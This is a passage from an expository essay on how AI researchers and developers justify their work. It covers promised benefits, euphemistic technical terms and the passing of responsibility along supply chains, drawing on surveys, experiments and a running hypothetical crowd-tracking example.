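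Researchers have a fairly plain interest in being able to use other people's work as training data. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 31% of 76 AI practitioners thought companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners who can work faster may earn more or advance sooner. But 64% of the practitioners opposed the practice even though it could benefit them. The sample was also small and came partly from mailing lists and social media. In O'Donovan's much larger survey, researchers were if anything more likely than the British public to want explicit permission, although a quarter of the public answered "don't know".

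Researchers are also less inclined to disown the effects of their work than the interviews might suggest. Nearly a quarter of the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected were about what users do with AI, and focusing on users can be a way of treating AI's creators as neutral. Yet two thirds of the researchers thought that whoever creates an AI system should have to answer for its effects. These views are compatible, because a creator can be partly responsible for a misuse that was easy to foresee. But it is easy to agree with a general principle, and the survey did not cover whether respondents would apply this one to their own last paper.

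### Telling an excuse from a reason

Nichol and colleagues say they make no claims about psychological processes. They classified sentences, and the same sentence can be an excuse from one person and a sound reason from another. One of their developers said that the tool "totally leaves it in the clinician's hands" and compared it to a cartoon dog that points at something and leaves people to go and look. This may have been a way to avoid thinking about the patients the tool gets wrong, but it may also have been an accurate description of how hospitals use it. An outsider cannot know what the developer was thinking, but can ask questions that distinguish these possibilities better than the quote alone does.

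"The clinician decides" is partly a claim about behaviour, so hospital records could test it. If clinicians reject many of the tool's wrong predictions, they are deciding. If they follow nearly all of them, perhaps because they have four minutes per patient, the tool's predictions determine the decision in practice. The developer cited no figures on this in the published extract, but people don't usually cite figures in conversation. The omission counts against the developer only if they have no figures when somebody asks and have never tried to get any.

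It also helps to ask whether the speaker would accept the same argument from a rival. Suppose a competitor sells a tool that misses twice as many sick patients and defends it by saying that the clinician has the last word. If our developer would call that reckless, then clinicians' judgement is not enough to make a tool safe, and the developer needs another reason to trust their own tool. This question comes closest to Bandura's idea because it identifies people who exempt only themselves, but it doesn't identify those who excuse the whole industry.

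A developer's actions to address the harm are harder to fake than their words. A developer who sincerely regards the clinician as the safeguard has good reason to help the clinician do that job. They might show how uncertain each prediction is, warn about groups of patients for whom the model works badly, and make the model easy to overrule. A developer who does none of this and mentions the clinician only when asked about errors is shifting the blame. Junior staff deserve some allowance, since they may have asked for a warning label and lost the argument.

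Finally, the speaker should be able to say what would change their mind. Our developer might answer that the company should withdraw or redesign the tool if a trial found that clinicians followed wrong predictions more often than they corrected them. Outsiders could later hold the developer to that answer. If the developer instead says that clinicians are responsible whatever the trial finds, then the developer's view doesn't depend on how clinicians behave, and the fact that the clinician makes the final decision was never the real reason for it. The developer may still have a respectable reason, such as a view about where the law should place liability, but would then have to defend that instead.

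In the extract, the developer made a checkable claim but gave no sign of having checked it. This is a reason to ask more, but not enough to diagnose moral disengagement. The colleague who trusted federal laws had gone slightly further, by first raising the possible misuse with their company and discussing it. The next question is whether anyone there asked how well those laws were working.

### When the diagnosis replaces the argument

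These questions are about how someone holds a belief, and the answers can't show whether the belief is true. A developer can be right that clinicians catch the errors without ever having looked at a hospital record, or wrong about it after studying the records carefully. So when a developer says that the clinician decides and a critic calls this displacement of responsibility, the critic hasn't addressed whether the clinician does decide.

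The charge is also hard to rebut, because a developer's denial can sound like another excuse and a determined critic can call even good evidence a rationalisation. Developers can likewise dismiss critics as envious or as making a career out of alarm, which Sykes and Matza called condemnation of the condemners. Both sides then discuss each other's motives, and nobody finds out what happens to the patients. Critics should therefore have to answer the same questions as developers. Someone who opposes a diagnostic tool, for example, should be able to say what trial result would make them accept it.

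It is fairest to answer the argument first and consider the speaker's motives only if the argument fails and they keep using it. A common exception is when a company won't release its records and a hospital has to decide how far to trust the developer's word. It is then reasonable to ask what the developer stands to lose if the tool turns out to be unsafe, but the hospital would do better to make access to the records a condition of buying the tool.

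## Justifying research by its promised benefits

Interviewers can ask developers about harms as well as benefits, but researchers choose which to mention in their papers. They often name a benefit in the first paragraph and never mention a harm. This is reasonable when the harm is too remote to mention, but sometimes researchers describe the benefit in place of a harm they should have discussed.

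Suppose Ines writes a paper about her crowd tracker and opens by saying that it helps find lost children, which is true. She then sees every gain in accuracy as a child found sooner, and by the conclusion she has thought about the children several times without considering the demonstrators. She hasn't lied, but she never weighed finding children against leaving demonstrators alone, so she never decided that the first matters more. Someone who had compared them might publish the same paper, but could also say roughly what each group stood to gain or lose.

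Advantageous comparison also diverts attention. Once Ines thinks of the rival's system, she asks which product is more restrained and stops asking whether either should follow people home. The claim that the rival would do worse if she stopped her work is a separate argument, because it is a prediction.

Some evidence suggests that people who have benefits in mind see fewer risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that both AI experts and the public perceived less risk where they perceived more benefit, and that risk influenced the experts' overall judgement of AI less than the public's. These are only correlations. Useful technology may be safer on average, and experts may have good reasons to worry less.

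### Search and rescue

Jackson and Scott (2026), in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, call one version of this habit "sidepromising". By their definition, academics sidepromise when they develop harmful technology but present it favorably by linking it to hypothetical future benefits and playing down or ignoring the harms.

Their main example is search and rescue. In papers spanning 20 years, they found the phrase in 155 from the International Conference on Robotics and Automation and in about 192 from a conference on human-robot interaction. Researchers gave rescue as a motivation for work as varied as a robot that expresses emotions through colour and vibration and a swarm of robots for entertainment. However, the counts include passing mentions, and 155 is a small share of the papers at a conference that accepts many hundreds a year.

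Much of the research on search-and-rescue drones concerns only the search. A drone that can find an injured hiker can also find someone running from soldiers, and Jackson and Scott think authors mention this far too rarely. They point to a set of training images for rescue drones that includes people running and people apparently hiding under cars, which they find hard to explain as rescue. Rescue is a more plausible explanation than they allow, because lost children sometimes hide from the strangers looking for them, but the same images would also help a pursuer.

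The machine learning cases are more varied. Jackson and Scott criticise medical papers that promise to "revolutionize" health care with language models, although American patients may still need an insurer's approval for treatment. They also criticise researchers who report more accurate climate models but leave out the emissions from training them. Their example from image generation is closer to advantageous comparison. The paper that introduced latent diffusion, a technique behind many image generators, briefly mentions harm to women but calls it "not clear" how much diffusion models add to the problem compared with other generative models. That may have accurately described what the researchers knew, but it framed the harm as a question of how much worse the new method was than older ones, which were already harmful.

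Face recognition fits the definition less well. Jackson and Scott call it a quintessential case because authors treat higher accuracy as an implicit good and ignore police and military uses. But many of these authors present the task as neutral classification and so don't promise anyone a benefit, which makes their silence about the harm a different kind of problem.

Jackson and Scott's paper is a work in progress that presents an argument, and they did not test anyone's motives. They think it is impossible to establish whether every author who mentions rescue sincerely intends it, so they ask whether rescue is among the most likely uses of the work. They also say they are not necessarily accusing researchers of deliberately misleading people. They think the pressure comes from needing the approval of both academic peers and funders, who are often military. Their definition has the same weakness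 that Dahl and Waltzer found in Bandura's, because someone must first decide that the technology is harmful.

### How often papers mention benefits and harms

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) gives a more systematic count, based on 100 of the most cited papers published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rated how well it connected the project to a need in society.

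| How the paper treats a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| States one but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies it rigorously | 4% |

The team rated papers fairly generously, putting a paper in the top category if it discussed society in as much detail as authors usually give to technical implications, whether or not the raters found it convincing. Even so, only two of the 100 papers mentioned any possible harm, and only one of those discussed it. At least 30 papers therefore named a societal need but no harm. The papers that mentioned no harm included some on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

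These figures support only part of Jackson and Scott's complaint. Two thirds of the papers promised no benefit to society. They justified the work by its accuracy, generality or speed, which isn't moral justification because it makes no moral claim. Promised benefits were therefore less common than the search-and-rescue examples might suggest, but the papers that did promise them rarely supported them well. The sample consists of influential papers, which may differ from ordinary ones, and all of them predate the impact statements NeurIPS introduced in 2020.

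Newer counts vary with the field. In *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, Barnett (2023) reviewed 171 papers from the previous five years on models that produce speech, music or other sound. She looked for effects beyond a model's immediate purpose, so inspiring musicians counted as a benefit but composing music did not. About 65% of the papers named a benefit, and 16 papers (9%) named a harm, such as fraud or copyright infringement, so at least 90 papers named a benefit and no harm. This is the clearest sign of one-sidedness in any of the counts. The harms were easy to see, since a model that can imitate a voice can help someone impersonate its owner.

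In robotics, by contrast, few papers mention any social or ecological impact, good or bad. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model to check nearly 50,000 papers from 2015 to early 2026 and found such a mention in only about 7%, a share that barely changed over the decade. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), by Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, found that 12% of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 had a research question about society, with no clear trend. That category combines work on harms, such as bias, with work on benefits, such as better health care, so the 12% figure is little help in judging the balance between them.

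Authors also repeat some claimed benefits without checking them. Roboticists often say that robots will take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) found 919 papers that used the phrase, of which 2.7% defined any of its terms and 8.7% named a specific job. Unless authors specify a job, they can't ask the people who do it, who might disagree that it is dull or might prefer a safer version of it to losing it to a robot.

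### An experiment with doctors

*Because I'm Worth It* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2010) tested whether a justification changes people's judgement, which counting sentences can't establish. The study surveyed 301 American doctors in hospital training. Drug companies offer such doctors gifts, which many critics consider unethical because gifts can influence what doctors prescribe. The researchers described the survey as about quality of life and values, and randomly assigned each doctor to one of three versions.

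Sixty doctors began by rating how acceptable it was to take things from industry, such as sponsored courses and gifts for personal use. Another 120 first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, pay and debt. The remaining 121 first answered those questions and also rated their agreement with a statement that some physicians think stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average acceptability of gifts was 2.86 in the first group, 3.13 in the second and 3.44 in the third.

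The doctors already knew how little they slept, so the second group learned nothing new. Thinking about their sacrifices was enough to make gifts seem more acceptable. Most of the doctors rejected the suggested excuse, yet their judgements varied the most between groups. Those who accepted it rated gifts as fairly acceptable in every group. An excuse may therefore influence people who would sincerely deny believing it, which would make moral disengagement hard to detect by asking.

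The result for the third group is harder to interpret because a doctor who reads that "some physicians" approve of gifts may conclude that gifts are more normal than they had thought. Sah and Loewenstein measured stated attitudes and did not observe whether anyone took a gift.

The result for tired doctors may not apply to AI researchers. The doctors justified accepting gifts on the grounds that they deserved something, whereas Ines justifies her project by its benefits to other people. Lack of sleep has no bearing on whether a gift distorts prescribing, but finding lost children is relevant to whether crowd tracking is worthwhile. If Ines thinks about the children and then judges her project more favourably, she is partly responding to a good reason. A fairer test would give AI researchers the same description of a project, including its benefits and harms, and ask a random half of them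 to write about the benefits before judging it. If that half listed fewer harms or approved the project more often, the difference would come from their attention to the benefits, since both halves had the same information.

### When the benefit is real

Some of the promised benefits have arrived. Jackson and Scott themselves report that drones have been used in a few hundred search-and-rescue operations, and that automatic person-detection software helped find a lost person in Poland in 2021. A reviewer who had struck out "search and rescue" as an empty phrase in 2010 would have been wrong about some of that work. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) severely criticize the claims in machine learning papers, but they also point out that one conference, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, has focused on deployed systems with measurable benefits for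 over three decades.

Leaving out a benefit can also hurt people. If a funder reads only about surveillance and rejects a person detector, a hiker it would have found may die, and nobody will count that death as a harm of caution. The robotics count suggests that such omissions are common. The language model classed all but 0.3% of the papers as relevant to at least one of the United Nations' goals for sustainable development, yet under 5% gave such a goal as a motivation. The goals are so broad that almost any engineering fits one of them, so most of these benefits are probably slight. But a roboticist who works on surgery and never mentions patients isn't describing the work neutrally either.

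Critics can be one-sided as well. Jackson and Scott say that medical papers must weigh the benefits of language models against a "proven track record of damaging cognitive functioning", but the study they cite is a survey in which office workers reported less mental effort. They also observe that drones have helped to rescue roughly as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. The comparison is sobering, but it concerns drones in general. To judge a single paper on person detection, one would have to estimate how much it adds to both rescues and strikes, which is hard.

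A more practical defence is that nobody takes the claims in opening paragraphs literally. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that experienced readers often dismiss them, but argue that the claims still help attract money and influence, and that later researchers can cite them as if the benefit had occurred. They want authors to support social claims with evidence about society, because a high score on a standard dataset doesn't show that anyone is better off.

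Researchers also say, fairly, that they can't predict how others will use a general method, but then they can't predict its benefits either. An author who can foresee that a detector will save hikers can also foresee that it will find fugitives, and one who can't foresee its uses shouldn't promise benefits. Jackson and Scott suggest setting a deadline for such promises. If a paper claims that a robot will be useful in rescues and nobody has corroborated this within, say, eight years, the publisher would remove the claim or add a note that it did not come true. They haven't tried this out, but it would at least give credit to authors whose promises were sound.

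### Rewriting an opening sentence

Not every paper needs a paragraph about society. The NeurIPS checklist, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reproduces, expects much research to be foundational and asks authors to point out harmful applications where there is a direct path to them. A proof about how fast an algorithm converges usually has no such path, whereas a person detector plainly does. A paper about one might begin with this invented but typical sentence:

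> Detecting people in drone images is essential for search and rescue, where every minute counts.

A balanced version could read:

> Drones have helped in a few hundred search-and-rescue operations. Our detector misses fewer people than earlier ones on a set of staged photographs, but no rescue team has tried it. Police and armies could use it unchanged to find people who are hiding from them. We trained it on images of people hiding, because lost children sometimes hide, and this also makes it more useful to pursuers. We think the likely gain for rescuers justifies publishing it, but we would reconsider if rescue teams found that it saved them no time.

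The new version keeps the benefit but separates what drones have already done from what this detector might do. It describes the harm as concretely as the benefit, without listing every imaginable misuse. The sentence about training images matters most because in it the authors explain a choice that helps both rescuers and pursuers. A reviewer may still think the choice was wrong, and could ask them to test how many lost children the detector would miss without those images.

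## Softened and technical wording

Ines can also leave the demonstrators out of her paper without promising anybody a benefit, by writing that her method "improves cross-camera association in dense scenes". That is true and clear to specialists, but it doesn't mention the people being followed or those following them. Bandura would see this as both euphemistic labelling, which softens the act, and dehumanisation, which removes the person affected by it, and technical phrases often combine the two.

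Wording matters because readers have to fill in most of what a sentence describes. In a review of research on how wording influences people, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) explain that readers build a mental model of a situation from a few verbal cues and what they already know. If Isabel orders a burger in a restaurant, readers assume that she saw a menu and will get a bill, but they assume neither if she asks for one at a friend's barbecue. Readers then use this model to judge what happened. "The police followed her home" makes them picture a street, a woman and perhaps her fear, whereas "the system maintained identity across cameras" makes them think of software. They could work out from the second sentence that somebody is walking home, but they have no particular reason to try. Abstract wording also tends to make events feel more distant and less emotional.

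### Experiments with softer words

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022) compares milder and harsher descriptions of the same acts, in experiments first published in 2021. The four studies involved 1,906 Americans, according to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021). Participants read statements about invented people, for example that Emily works at a meat processing plant or that she works at a slaughterhouse. In the first two studies they rated how much they agreed with the action and how truthful the statement was, and in the third they judged the person who made the statement. People thought better of an act when the statement used the milder term. They considered both kinds of statement largely truthful and trusted speakers who used either kind much more than they trusted liars, so a euphemism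 is safer for the speaker than a lie.

However, a milder term often contains less information. Some meat processing plants slaughter no animals, so a reader who minds Emily's job less when it is described this way may be drawing a sensible conclusion. In the fourth study, Walker and colleagues told some participants more about what had happened. The wording still had an effect, but a smaller one, which suggests that vagueness explains only part of the effect.

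Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, found a similar result for bribery and fraud. Across their studies, with 3,081 participants in total, softer labels made the offences seem less serious and made people less keen to punish them. Having people translate the labels back into plain words again reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A euphemism can dull a reaction even when its meaning is clear. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, 24 volunteers saw swear words and stand-ins such as "F-word", and had weaker physical responses to the stand-ins.

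Softer wording can have a modest effect on moral judgement. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 38 people read 40 very short stories in three versions: one with a direct word such as "lie", one with a softer word such as "conceal", and one in which nobody did anything wrong. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average severity rating was 4.09 for the direct versions, 3.61 for the softened ones and 0.74 for the harmless ones. Softer words lowered the ratings by about a tenth of the scale, and people still clearly disapproved. Some of that drop may reflect a difference between the acts themselves, since concealing something is arguably not as bad as lying about it. Participants who enjoy thinking hard were influenced about as much as the others, although a sample of 38 is too small to rule out a difference.

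Scepticism may not protect people from euphemisms. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports that euphemisms made unethical business practices more acceptable, even to people who considered companies hypocritical. Most of the euphemisms also made people less likely to say they would sign a petition against the practice.

Writers can soften an act by leaving out who did it. Fausey and Boroditsky, in *How much for a transitive?*, asked people how much they would blame someone for an accident and how much that person should pay. In one experiment, as Flusberg and colleagues describe it, a woman accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Readers blamed her more, and wanted her to pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Tonković and colleagues (2022) repeated two of the experiments in *Preregistered direct replication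 of the linguistic frame effect*. They confirmed the findings in English but got mixed results in Croatian, according to *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Sentences without an agent sound evasive in English but are a normal way to describe accidents in some other languages, which might explain the difference.

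### When the choice is one's own

Most of these experiments concern a stranger's conduct, whereas Ines has to judge her own. *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) comes closer to her situation because its participants made a choice that affected someone else. Each of 567 Americans decided whether they or another participant would get 50 cents. In one version, the options were to steal or not to steal from the other person. In other versions, the researchers replaced "steal" with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" and changed nothing else. When the options were about stealing, 29.5% let the other person have the money, compared with 5.0% when the options were about boosting. A separate group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each option sounded, and their ratings predicted these differences well.

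Most of the effect came from the word "steal". Generosity did not differ reliably among "take", "demand", "give" and "donate". For Ines, this suggests that replacing "associate" with "stalk" might have a much larger effect than replacing it with "track", which might do little. But "stalk" would be unfair to an engineer looking for a lost child. "Follow" is plain enough and leaves open whether the following is wrong.

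It is unclear how far these results apply to experts. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020), 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 people without legal training read about someone injuring or killing another person. Half read gruesome descriptions and half read plain ones. The gruesome wording made the people without legal training condemn the acts more, but it had no measurable effect on the judges or lawyers. Flusberg and colleagues describe a similar result for basketball fans, who rated a player the same whether he "made 60%" of his free throws or "missed 40%", because they already knew this was poor. But doctors choosing between treatments in an unfamiliar, abstract exercise still respond differently to "survival" and "death". Knowing about the thing being judged seems to help. Ines is an expert on tracking,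 but she may know very little about what it is like to be followed home by the police.

### People as "objects"

In 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and Abeba Birhane, who had earlier counted the values in machine learning papers, published a study with colleagues in *Nature* on computer vision, the part of machine learning that interprets images. According to Lindsay Clark of The Register, the team collected more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, says the documents span four decades. Five times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s were linked to later patents that enable surveillance.

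The researchers also hand-coded the contents of 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cited them. Clark reports that 90% of these papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. This is strong evidence that people are a main subject of computer vision, but weaker evidence of surveillance, because software that lets a surgeon turn a page with a hand gesture also extracts data about a human. Scimex's press release *Big Brother IS watching you!* ignores this distinction when its headline says that most of the research "is for spying on people". The fivefold increase is in the number of papers, not their share of the field, which published far more in the 2010s. A patent that cites a paper shows that somebody saw a use for the method, but its developers may not have intended that use, and the product may never have been built.

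The study found that many documents refer to people as "objects". LatestLY's *5-Fold Surge in Research Linked to Surveillance-Enabling Patents, Study Finds* quotes Birhane, who calls "object" an umbrella term "often synonymous with 'people'". Kalluri and her colleagues argue that this wording lets authors avoid saying that they target humans, and makes it normal to study humans without special consideration. In a 2023 preprint of the study, covered in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, they also described computer vision as "a foundational layer for a paradigm of surveillance".

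The word "object" can be innocent. An object detector draws boxes around whatever it has learned to recognise, such as cars, dogs, chairs and people, and the same equations apply to all of them, so it would be odd to write "person" when describing the equations. But suppose Ines calls her paper "Multi-object tracking in dense scenes", and every object in her test videos is a pedestrian. "Tracking pedestrians in crowds" would be a more accurate title. Her choice of title may also affect the review, since a reviewer who would ask whether the pedestrians agreed to appear in the videos might not think to ask this about objects.

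Bland words may also escape the resistance that insults provoke. Flusberg and colleagues mention an experiment in which a message about "a plague of immigrants" made readers more favourable to immigration. "Object" insults nobody, so few people are likely to protest. The *Nature* study analysed documents, so it can't show whether authors who write "object" think less about people. They may just be using the word their supervisors taught them.

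### Which terms to keep

A writer can check a technical term by rewriting the sentence to mention the person the term leaves out. If the new sentence is false or less exact, the term is worth keeping. Otherwise, the writer loses nothing by using plain words. By this test, "object" is worth keeping in the detector's equations but not in Ines's title.

European data protection law defines a "data subject" as an identified or identifiable person whom some data is about. The term sounds cold, but it is more exact than "person" because data subjects have rights, such as seeing the data and in some cases demanding its deletion. However, it can draw attention to the wrong people. Ines might write that all data subjects in her study gave consent. That could be true of the volunteers she filmed, but the demonstrators whom the police later follow were never in her videos. She should keep the term for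 the volunteers and write a separate sentence about the demonstrators.

The term "false positive" is also worth keeping, because it lets people calculate a harm they might otherwise underestimate. Suppose the police search a march of 10,000 people for 20 suspects, using a system that wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most 20 suspects, so most of the people it flags will be innocent. "The system sometimes makes mistakes" is plainer but much less informative. The best version gives both the rate and the result: "At a 1% false positive rate, police would stop about 100 innocent people at a march of this size."

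"Edge case" is more often a problem. Engineers use it for an input near the limits of what a system can handle, such as two people who swap places behind a pillar, and the term is fine for that. But Ines's model relies partly on gait, so it may also fail for people in wheelchairs. If she calls them an edge case, she implies that the model fails because they are unusual, when it may fail because of whom her team filmed. "The model loses most wheelchair users, because we filmed only three" is more exact, and the team can see from it what to do next. If they do nothing, a shopping centre will take longer to find a lost child who uses a wheelchair.

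"Misuse" only makes sense if somebody has defined the proper use. If Ines's company sells the model under a contract that forbids tracking demonstrators, and the police do it anyway, "misuse" is accurate, but it isn't if the contract allows the tracking. The sentence "we sold the model to a police force, which used it to follow demonstrators" is better in both cases because it mentions the seller as well as the user. The writer can then add whether the contract forbade it.

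"Unintended consequence" is the least useful of these terms, because readers easily take "unintended" to mean "unforeseen". Ines has never wanted the police to follow demonstrators, but since reading the news report she has known that they do, and that a better model will help them. The tracking is now unintended but foreseen. She could write instead: "We expected some customers to use this on demonstrators, and we released it because we thought the benefit to lost children was greater." Some readers will disagree with her, but they will know what she decided. If she had no idea, "we did not foresee this" is just as short and much clearer.

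### Would plainer words change the research?

None of these experiments tested machine learning researchers, and none tracked how participants behaved in their jobs. Most measured stated attitudes, and Capraro and Vanzo measured a task choice worth 50 cents. The experiments give some reason to think softer words make harmful work look more acceptable, but they don't show that a researcher who writes "person" instead of "object" will build anything different.

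Published studies also probably exaggerate how much wording matters. Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement that described the same facts in positive or negative terms. The average effect fell from half a standard deviation to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They add that the findings hardest to replicate seem to be those in which a very subtle change of wording dramatically changes real behaviour. Nobody has systematically studied how long such effects last. Ines has read "cross-camera association" every day for years. The phrase may have shaped how she thinks about her work, or she may no longer notice it.

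Moral disengagement could also lead to softened wording. Researchers who have already stopped thinking about the people in their videos may prefer words that don't remind them of those people. If a journal made them write "pedestrian", they would change the word and carry on with the project.

Researchers may also have social reasons to keep the usual terms. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) found that American partisans considered speakers who used their own side's terms more trustworthy and moral than speakers who described the same events neutrally. Laboratories differ from political parties, but a junior researcher who says "follows people home" in a meeting may well sound like an activist to colleagues who say "association". A whole team would find it easier to change its vocabulary than one member would alone.

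A conference could test whether plainer abstracts change what researchers do by requiring a random half of the authors who submit tracking papers to state in the abstract whom their system detects and who is likely to use it. A year later, the organisers could compare how many authors in each half had restricted the licence on their code, withheld a model or moved to a different project. If the numbers were similar, readers would still have learned more from the new abstracts, but the requirement would not have changed the research.

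## Passing responsibility to managers, users, regulators and machines

Ines could describe her work plainly, admit that the police use it to follow demonstrators home, and still feel that this has little to do with her. She can say that her managers chose the customer, which displaces responsibility, or that she was only one of the six people who built the model, which diffuses it. A colleague can check the first claim by asking the managers what they decided and what they knew. The second is harder to check because nobody knows how to divide responsibility for a released model among six people.

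### The problem of many hands

When work passes through several organisations, people can displace and diffuse responsibility at the same time. Suppose police stop the wrong woman after a night-time demonstration because a crowd-tracking system confused her with someone else, and four groups contributed to the mistake.

| Link in the chain | What the group did | Who they think should have prevented the mistake |
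|---|---|---|
| Dataset: a university group | Filmed its volunteers only in daylight | Whoever trains a model on the videos |
| Model: Ines's team | Reported one average accuracy figure, which hid poor results at night | The product staff, who know the customers |
| Product: the company's software staff | Showed officers the word "match" with no measure of confidence | The police, who should check before they act |
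| User: a police officer | Stopped the woman without looking at the footage | The company, which sold the system as accurate |

If any one of the four had acted differently, the woman would have got home undisturbed. All four are causes under a test that Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, because each was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Each group is also right that its own part was not enough to cause it. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a result that it is very hard to say fairly how responsible any one of them is. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began and everyone can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

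Sometimes no single part is faulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from how components interact, and that such a risk appears only once somebody uses the finished system. Ines's light correction and a colleague's clothing recogniser might each work well alone but together make two dark coats look identical.

### How engineers describe their place in the chain

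For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team. Programmers usually divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. This is sound engineering, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches engineers to treat the people affected as one more detail outside their module.

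They said this at every stage of the chain. An academic who had developed a general way to make models more accurate, with potentially endless uses, said his only concern was the general ways people can abuse machine learning. An engineer compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. He couldn't see how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Further down the chain, another engineer, who built translation demos from open-source components, did not take full responsibility for those components. He also left any bias in the translations to the next engineer, who he was sure would know about it, and put the final responsibility on the client. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be facts, not making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much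 use to them.

Engineers who work closer to the customer can still pass responsibility to managers. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients said his company vetted its customers, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them because he could then "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The engineers also described ethics as somebody else's task within their own companies. One said nobody had given him time for it, and some teams passed their ethics paperwork to contractors.

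Yet in the same interviews, one engineer described how her team took responsibility without being asked. A client wanted software to track garment workers and called the project "object tracking". The engineer watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record resting workers as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who looked at the footage. Her account of what the team did is evidence against the idea that engineers in a long chain can't act. The 27 interviews can't show how common either reaction is.

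Developers can also leave a problem to whoever finishes the product. The developers in *This is Just a Prototype* did this in effect, because they thought ethical concerns were irrelevant during development. But the person who finishes the product may reasonably assume that the people who chose the data have already considered the problem.

### The law, the client and the user

Other people have often set the terms of the work before it starts. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, split evenly between academia, government and private companies. They described themselves as bound by the law, their employer and their clients. One said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, while ethics is "nice to think about". Another felt guided by the motto of a "highly,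 highly ethical company" but could not remember it.

Orr and Davis noticed that clients had power but lacked technical knowledge, while practitioners had the knowledge but little power. As one academic put it, somebody always tells you "what to do, not how to do it". But much of what matters morally depends on how the work is done. A client who asks for more clicks may never learn that the model gets them from people who gamble compulsively, and the data scientist who knows this can say that the client asked for clicks. Preventing the harm would take both the client's power and the data scientist's knowledge. The practitioners accepted some responsibility for their technical choices, and one worried that they made trade-offs "naively" and in line with their own experience.

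After release, they also passed responsibility to users and to the machines themselves. One former technology supplier compared the job to making guns for an army. Another imagined a fatal medical error and defended the designers by saying that the system was complicated and accidents happen. That might be true, but *What's my role?* (2024) cites a warning that people can excuse themselves by saying bugs in machine learning are inevitable.

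Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, found the same reliance on users among six people at five companies. All six thought ethics useful, but answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. They took precautions. A developer of medical software, for instance, had removed functions to make the system more predictable. But they left the main responsibility to users, such as doctors who must make informed decisions. Workers who use a neural network may not need to understand it, but they do need to know when to distrust it. One respondent wondered how to make clear to users that the information would not always be perfect, but had not really spoken to any.

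A user who misapplies a system sometimes deserves the blame. If the company warns the police that the tracker is unreliable at night and an officer ignores the warning, most of the blame belongs to the officer. If the screen shows "match" and the officer has ten seconds to act, the company has made the mistake easy. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in such positions "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for accidents they could not control. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over instantly from a self-driving car. A clearer screen would not prevent deliberate misuse, such as a police force tracking demonstrators, but a seller who knows about it can still restrict or end the contract.

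Developers can also pass responsibility to regulators. The medical developer told Vakkuri and colleagues that clear and strict rules led the company to think about ethics "even less". The researchers nevertheless concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues. Both may be right, since a rule can solve the problem it covers while discouraging people from looking for others. Even while relying on the rules, the developer felt personally responsible for the well-being of some users.

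### Experiments on delegation and shared decisions

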